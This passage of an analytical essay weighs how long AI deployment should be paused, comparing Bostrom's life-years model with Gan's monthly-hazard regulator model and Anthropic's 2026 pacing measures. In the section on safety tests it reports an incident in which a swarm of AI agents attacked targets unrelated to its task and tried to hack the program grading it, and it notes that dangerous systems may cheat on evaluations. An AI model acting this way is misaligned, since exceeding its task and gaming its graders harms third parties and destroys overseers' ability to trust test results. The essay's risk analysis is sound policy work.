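To measure the difference, we can give later generations the same weight as in the first example of an impersonal view, which was 400 years of life for each person now alive, unchanged by AI. If the deaths are separate and the survivors rebuild the population, the now-or-never cutoff stays at 97%, because later generations exist whatever happens. If everyone lives or dies together, the cutoff falls to 76%. If the risk of death is 80%, someone with these values should accept it when the deaths are separate but refuse it when everyone would die together, even though each living person faces the same odds in both cases.

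Bostrom replied that we might reasonably judge a lottery in which somebody kills people differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results were equally good or bad. That distinction may be a defense for a bystander, but it is less of a defense for a developer who knows the risk and launches anyway. Bostrom also said that some egalitarians care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. They would have a reason to think the 97% killing worse than the gamble, because the killing leaves a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else dead. This second reply is stronger, but the critic can still say that both options are terrible.

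Counting expected deaths also raises the highest tolerable probability of misalignment if misaligned AI wouldn't kill everyone. Bostrom suggests it could plausibly be 100%. For example, if misaligned AI would kill 60% of people on average, even certain misalignment would mean a 60% risk of death, well below the 97% cutoff. But this assumes that the survivors would get their 1,400 years, and a misaligned AI might not cure them. If they got only their ordinary 40 years, launching would cut life expectancy from 40 years to 16.

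### What living people want for the future

Most living people also have wishes about what happens after they die. Kulveit's objection on this point led to a long argument on LessWrong about whether a model of living people's welfare could omit those wishes.

One of Habryka's two test cases was to apply the model to earlier generations, who he thought would have staked everything on very slim hopes of immortality. This is only partly right. With 40 years of life at stake and 1,400 to gain, the model without discounting accepts a gamble only if the chance of success is at least about 3%, and a 3% discount rate raises that minimum to 56%. But under the model, a generation that did not discount the future would still have accepted a 95% risk of extinction, which is enough to support his argument.

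In his other case, everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until they die. Habryka was confident that almost any elected politician would call this a catastrophe. A model that includes only the welfare of living people would count the sadness of those who wanted children, and perhaps the hardship of growing old with nobody younger to help. It would not count the end of humanity as a further loss.

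A broader person-affecting view could count what living people want as well as how their lives go. If a grandmother wants humanity to continue, extinction frustrates her wish even if she dies peacefully before it happens. In his reply to Kulveit, Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences but leaves the wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk. The omission matters because even a modest concern for later generations can turn a wait of months into one of years, as in the recalculation described earlier.

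Haggstrom thinks the narrow focus lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for his conclusions, because Bostrom can always say they follow from a view he doesn't fully hold. Haggstrom holds authors responsible for which analysis they publish now and which they postpone. He also anticipates the reply that people who refuse the gamble are confused about their own interests. He calls this a kind of paternalism, and does not favour it when pursuing longer lives carries a 95% chance that everyone dies.

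Kulveit similarly predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration and ignore its narrow assumptions. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible but still thought the view was worth studying on its own, as one of several to be weighed in a "moral parliament". That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a launch date calculated from one view doesn't settle when to launch.

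### How soon people would stop dying

The calculations so far follow Bostrom's model in assuming that the death rate falls on the day superintelligence is successfully launched. Yet Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because many treatments need extensive clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. Superintelligence might well find better treatments and shorten the trials, but factories would still have to make the treatments, and doctors would have to give them to billions of people.

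The law could also delay treatment. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether people could legally have tiny repair machines put in their bodies. Current laws probably wouldn't allow it, but superintelligence might lead governments to change them quickly, and patients could travel to international waters for treatment.

Forecasts of medical progress are often bolder than this. In Haggstrom's account, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines in a 2024 essay that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. The title of a LessWrong post, *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, quotes a forecast that this could happen in about five to ten years. But a discovery doesn't lower the death rate until patients receive the resulting treatment.

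Rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine developed with generative AI, shows how much work remains after a drug is discovered. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of about 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by about 20 in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but such a small, short trial cannot show whether the drug helps people live longer.

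Death rates also depend on many things other than new drugs. American life expectancy rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024. Arias and colleagues attribute 45% of the improvements behind that rise to fewer deaths from accidental injuries, and less than 16% to fewer deaths from heart disease and cancer combined. Curing ageing would require very different advances from those behind this rise.

A long gap between launch and cures often does not weaken the case for speed. If cures always arrive ten years after the launch, postponing the launch by a year also postpones the cures by a year. The extra deaths come in the eleventh year instead of the first. The people now alive will be older by then, so about 1% of them would die in that year, compared with 0.75% this year. With 10% safety progress and no discounting, the gap raises the launch threshold for the present population from 6% to about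 9%.

The gap changes who loses from a delay. Most people dying today would die too soon to be helped even if the launch were tomorrow, and the people who lose would be those with about a decade to live. The 80-year-old has a 44% chance of surviving ten years.

The length of the gap matters less than how far a year's delay in AI would push back the cures. Hospitals, factories and systems for running trials can improve while general AI is delayed. If they are the main bottleneck, a year's delay might push back the cures by only six months. That would halve the extra deaths and the cut in risk needed to justify the delay.

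For impatient people, the gap also makes AI less worth having at all. With Bostrom's death rate and a 3% discount rate, waiting ten years for cures lowers the now-or-never cutoff from 44% to 31%, so a 40% risk becomes too high. Without discounting, the cutoff falls only from 97% to 96%.

### Medical AI without general AI

Guy Raveh suggested in a comment on Barnett's post that people might not have to choose between safety and medicine if specialised systems could provide the cures. He pointed out that many of AI's scientific successes have come from tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and not from the language models that cause most of the worry. In principle, society could develop medical tools faster and general systems more slowly.

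Barnett replied in March 2026 that AlphaFold would do much less for human health than general AI agents able to replace human workers in many jobs, because medicine depends on the wider economy to discover, manufacture and deliver treatments. He argued that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, which also needed other industries, including large plants for liquefying helium. He therefore expects that better medical AI alone would not reverse ageing, cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease. He thinks the abilities that make general AI useful also make it dangerous, so removing the danger would mean losing much of the benefit.

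The MRI example is persuasive, but it also suggests that fast cures from general AI are less likely, because even an economy run by AI agents would take time to build new industries. Specialised AI could make waiting more attractive without doing everything that general AI could do. If it only halved the present death rate, the undiscounted launch threshold would fall from 6% to about 3%.

The next table shows how much the now-or-never cutoffs depend on what medicine could achieve without general AI. It gives the cutoffs for the present population, without discounting, assuming this medicine would eventually achieve the same death rate as a successful launch.

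| When other medicine achieves the same death rate | Cutoff if launch brings cures at once | Cutoff if cures take ten years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 97% | 97% |
| In 30 years | 32% | 26% |
| In ten years | 8% | 0% |

If other medicine would produce cures in ten years, an immediate launch helps only those who would otherwise die within the decade. If the launch also takes ten years to produce cures, it saves nobody. If it produces them immediately, age makes an even bigger difference. The 80-year-old should still accept a risk of up to 56%, but the 20-year-old should accept no more than about 0.2%.

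The cutoff in Jones's second model changes just as sharply. With risk aversion over consumption (γ) set to 2, the cutoff is 29% when AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate. If specialised medicine would halve the death rate anyway, general AI adds only the growth, and the cutoff drops to about 4%. At a 10% risk, two planners with the same values should therefore give opposite advice if one agrees with Barnett about medical AI and the other with Raveh.

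Longer lives without general AI would also make people's discount rates matter more. People who no longer expected to die soon would lose less by waiting, so how long they waited would depend mostly on how willing they were to delay a better life. Bostrom considers a case with an 80% risk in which safety work goes quickly once the AI exists and later slows down. At his usual death rate and 3% discounting, the best wait is 6.3 years. If other medicine had already lowered the death rate as far as a successful launch would, the best wait would be 18 years at 3% discounting and nearly 34 years at 1.5%.

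## Short pauses near deployment and the pacing proposals of 2026

In most of Bostrom's calculations, the catastrophe probability falls by the same fraction every year. The waits of 18 and 34 years come from a more detailed model, in which safety work goes faster at some times than at others. With the death rate he usually assumes, that model often favours a pause of only months or a few years. Relatively few people would die during such a short pause, and people with very different values may be able to agree on it.

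### Hurry first, then pause

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody can build the system yet. Researchers study weaker models and have to guess which methods will carry over, so he expects moderate safety progress. Phase 2 begins when developers have a system they could launch. They can then examine it directly, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He expects progress in Phase 2 to be very fast for weeks or months, fast for about a year, roughly as fast as in Phase 1 for several years, and very slow after that.

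His rule is still to delay launch whenever the risk is above the threshold. The threshold is low while safety improves quickly and jumps when that improvement slows, so the best pause often ends just as a period of fast safety progress ends.

Suppose the risk falls at a rate of 90% a year for three months, 50% for the next year, 10% for five years and 1% from then on. These rates are made up, but they follow the pattern he describes. With realistic death rates, the best pauses are as follows.

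| Risk when the system is ready | No discounting | 3% discounting, life no better after success | 3% discounting, life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| 20% | 15 months | 25 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 6 years 3 months | 6 years 3 months | 15 months |

When the risk starts at 20% and progress is a steady 10% a year, the people in the first and last columns want launch dates eight years apart. With the burst of progress, both should wait 15 months. If the risk starts at 50%, they disagree again, because the burst still leaves a 14% risk and reducing it further is slow.

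Lower discounting lengthens the pause when success would make life much better, but can shorten it when success would only make life longer. In Bostrom's tables, lower discounting lengthens the pause most clearly when medicine has already cut the death rate.

He also lets people choose how long Phase 1 lasts. A month of safety work achieves more once the system exists, so it can make sense to build it quickly and use some of the time saved for a pause, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, where the system would otherwise take five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

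People who agree about the pause can still disagree about whether to bring the whole schedule forward. Doing so by a year would prevent a year of deaths but lose a year of Phase 1 safety work. If that work cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone who doesn't discount should hurry only if the risk at launch would be below about 6%. The limit is about 24% for someone who discounts at 3% and expects a life ten times as good, and about 1% for someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival and puts the danger from other causes at 0.1% a year. If the risk at the end of the pause would be 10%, only the person who discounts, of these three, should want to hurry.

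The calculation also assumes that hurrying does no harm beyond the lost time. Developers in a race might take shortcuts, which would weaken everyone's case for hurrying.

### Letting tests decide

A fixed pause makes little sense if developers can learn during the pause how dangerous their system is. In another version of the model, the risk at the start of Phase 2 is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

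The average risk is 50% at the start and 40% by the first test. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the expected pause is still short.

These tests can identify a terrible system but are poor at judging a fairly safe one. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20% risk eight times in ten. The tests also assume that a dangerous system doesn't cheat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. If dangerous systems can manipulate their results, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety.

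### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom thinks the side effects depend on who imposes the pause. He most favours a pause in which a leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but leads are only a few months long.

A government can impose a longer pause. But an exemption for national security could move the work into the military, and developers might move to other countries. An international ban could prevent that if inspectors could check that large data centres were idle. But countries might still cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and enforcement strict enough to prevent cheating might push the world towards totalitarianism.

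If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. AI may also advance in a sudden jump after a pause if chips and algorithms keep improving during it, which would give society less time to adjust.

A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom suggests this could happen if leaders hesitate on each launch date and keep putting it off, as a swimmer who has decided to swim may still hesitate at the edge of cold water. Ordinary discounting would need a rate of around 50% a minute to explain the swimmer's hesitation, so a constant yearly rate cannot represent this kind of impatience.

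For someone hoping for 1,400 more years of life, a 1% chance that the pause never ends is nearly as bad as another percentage point of catastrophe risk. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive may mind a permanent pause much less, provided a world without advanced AI is reasonably safe.

### A monthly limit on danger

Gan models a regulator who promises that the danger will not exceed a certain level in any month and that no stage of AI development will be more than a year late. The regulator makes the second promise because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

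The model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost every intellectual task. It uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. That risk is far above the researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10%.

As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the chance of survival is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. A 75% catastrophe probability corresponds to an H of 1.386. A lab can lower H by pausing development to do safety research, which makes all its later models safer. But the current model remains dangerous during the pause. For a short pause,

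hazard removed per month = m × A − w

Here m is the rate at which safety research reduces later danger, A is the remaining cumulative hazard, and w is the monthly hazard of pausing. At the start of the scenario, mA − w is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117.

A month's pause at the start lowers the catastrophe probability from 75% to about 72%, which avoids some 240 million expected deaths. In an ordinary month, about five million people die, or 0.06% of those alive. Even if AI would have saved all five million, the pause avoids nearly 50 times as many expected deaths as it allows.

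Given that trade-off, the value judgements hardly matter. Counting future generations and being risk-averse over life-years both strengthen the case for the pause, and discounting could reverse it only at a rate above 100% a year.

### If safety research is weak

That agreement depends on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. The next table shows the same formula's results for less effective research and for a lower probability of catastrophe.

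| Productivity of safety research | Effect of a month's pause if the full-speed risk is 75% | Effect if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| As in Gan's scenario | Falls 3.0 points | Falls 0.77 points |
| A quarter of that | Falls 0.69 points | Falls 0.19 points |
| A twentieth of that | Falls 0.09 points | Falls 0.02 points |
| None | Rises 0.06 points | Rises 0.02 points |

If the risk is 75%, people with different values should still agree to the pause even if research is only a twentieth as productive as in the scenario. If the risk is 10%, a much smaller drop in productivity is enough to make them disagree. To accept the pause, someone who counts only deaths among living people needs it to cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, while someone who discounts at 3% and expects a life ten times as good needs a cut of about 0.26. If research is a quarter as productive as in the scenario, only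 the first of these two should accept. If it is a twentieth as productive, both should refuse, but someone who only wants humanity to survive should still accept.

If safety research is too weak, the regulator also cannot keep both the monthly risk limit and the deadline it promised. Gan sets the limit at about 1.6% for each of three companies, close to the 1% that the AI Futures Project suggested as an example. Without safety research, the danger from the final model alone would be 57 times the combined limit. A lab doing only safety research would need 17 months to bring that danger within the limit. Development can take at most 30 months, so no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

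One plan meets both if research is at least 69% as productive. The lab spends a year on safety alone, then develops AI at the original pace while putting all its spare computing power into safety. If research only just reaches the 69% threshold, the probability of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years but all of it over the first two, so someone who thinks only two years ahead would consider the plan terrible.

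If the regulator keeps the monthly limit and lets the deadline slip, the delay grows to 25 months when research is half as productive and 52 months when it is a quarter as productive. About 3% of people now alive would die in 52 months. If the full-speed risk is still 75%, the probability of catastrophe also rises by 20 percentage points in the slowest case, because the lab spends so long with dangerous models. A low monthly limit can permit a high total risk. At the limit of 4.9% a month for all three companies together, the total over 30 months would be about 77%.

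### Early months or late ones

Gan finds that the earliest months of a pause are usually worth the most, while Bostrom would hurry through the early period and pause at the end. They disagree about when safety research is most productive and when AI becomes dangerous.

In Gan's main scenario, research is equally productive throughout, and everything learned from early models still protects later ones. An early pause therefore makes more of the development period safer. Stopping is also safer early on, because the monthly hazard at full speed rises from 0.005 at the start to 1.2 at the end, with three-quarters of the danger in the last three months. From about month 16, a pause adds more danger than it removes if safety research continues only at its usual level.

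In Bostrom's model, the main source of danger is the launch, so developers can hold a finished system for a year without it causing a catastrophe. Gan instead assumes that a system is dangerous while it is running, so waiting with a very capable one is risky.

The best time for a pause is later if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons become outdated. In Gan's calculations, neither change has much effect alone. But if productivity triples over the period and half of what researchers learn stops being useful, the best start for a year-long pause moves from the beginning to month nine. Starting in month nine cuts the catastrophe probability by 48 points, and starting at once cuts it by 45, so the choice between these dates affects the risk far less than the choice of whether to pause.

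The incident Amodei describes supports Gan's assumption about danger, since those agents did harm while they were still being graded. But Amodei also has a reason to expect safety research to become more productive. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

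### Adopting slowly while learning about harms

A society can also use AI in a few places first and expand as it learns. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), one of the papers Gan builds on, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that adoption should be gradual when people can learn about a technology's harms over time.

A simple example, not taken from their paper, shows how the discount rate can matter. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of doing permanent harm, equal each year to the benefit it would otherwise bring, and society can find out whether it is harmful by waiting two years. Adopting now gives 80% of the full benefit on average, because the 10% chance of harm cancels part of the 90% chance of success. Waiting gives 90% of the benefit on average, but two years late. Waiting is better if the discount rate is below about 6% a year, so a society that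 discounts at 3% should wait and one that discounts at 8% should not.

If waiting six months would settle the question, it is worthwhile at any discount rate below about 24%. Patient and impatient people should therefore agree on a short delay like this, but may disagree about a long one. If society could quickly undo the harm, there would be little reason to wait at any discount rate, so it makes sense to begin where mistakes are easiest to correct.

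### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that AI could advance faster than anyone could understand or control once it automated AI research. They also believed that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

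Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in his September essay. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm like the one in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the files that contain the trained model. No incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more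 than 100 technical staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

The reasons for the six weeks did not include discounting or deaths from delay. Amodei does care about what people lose by waiting. In September he wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he gave three reasons for rejecting a full pause: AI's great benefits, the need to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He objects to treating the chance of disaster as fixed, like a roll of the dice, because it depends on how people build AI.

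The six-week delay resembles the kind of pause Bostrom favours because a company near the front gives up some of its lead. But it comes before training, when it is often better to hurry in Bostrom's model and better to do safety work in Gan's. Another Anthropic commitment is closer to Bostrom's timing. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposes that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days.

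Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, responds for the AI Futures Project that Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's takeoff model to estimate that the waiting periods would lose researchers little time, because they could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

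The next table shows how many people would die during each delay and how much the delay would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe to offset those deaths. As before, it assumes that AI would have saved all of these people. It also assumes that starting training six weeks late postpones successful AI by six weeks.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Deaths in that time | Break-even cut in risk |
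|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | 6 weeks | 7 million | 0.09 points |
| 14-day wait after training | 37 days | 6 million | 0.08 points |
| 60-day wait after training | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 points |
| Amodei's extra year or two | 1 to 2 years | 62 to 124 million | 0.75 to 1.5 points |

Someone who counts only living people could support any of these measures if it made AI even slightly safer. Time preference might matter only for the last one. If the risk is 10% and a two-year delay would halve it, that five-point cut is more than enough for someone who doesn't discount. But someone who discounts at 3% a year and expects life after AI to be ten times as good would want a cut of more than six points.

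Critics who favour more caution mostly object that the measures do too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, whereas Amodei hopes that one or two years would achieve a great deal. They disagree about how quickly safety research works and what China would do, and they could do so even if they shared the same values.

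But a slowdown of many years would bring back the disagreements about values. As in the comparison with Barnett, someone who counts only the deaths of living people would support a ten-year delay only if it cut the risk by about 7.5 percentage points. That could be easy if the risk starts at 75%, but it is impossible if the risk starts at 5%.
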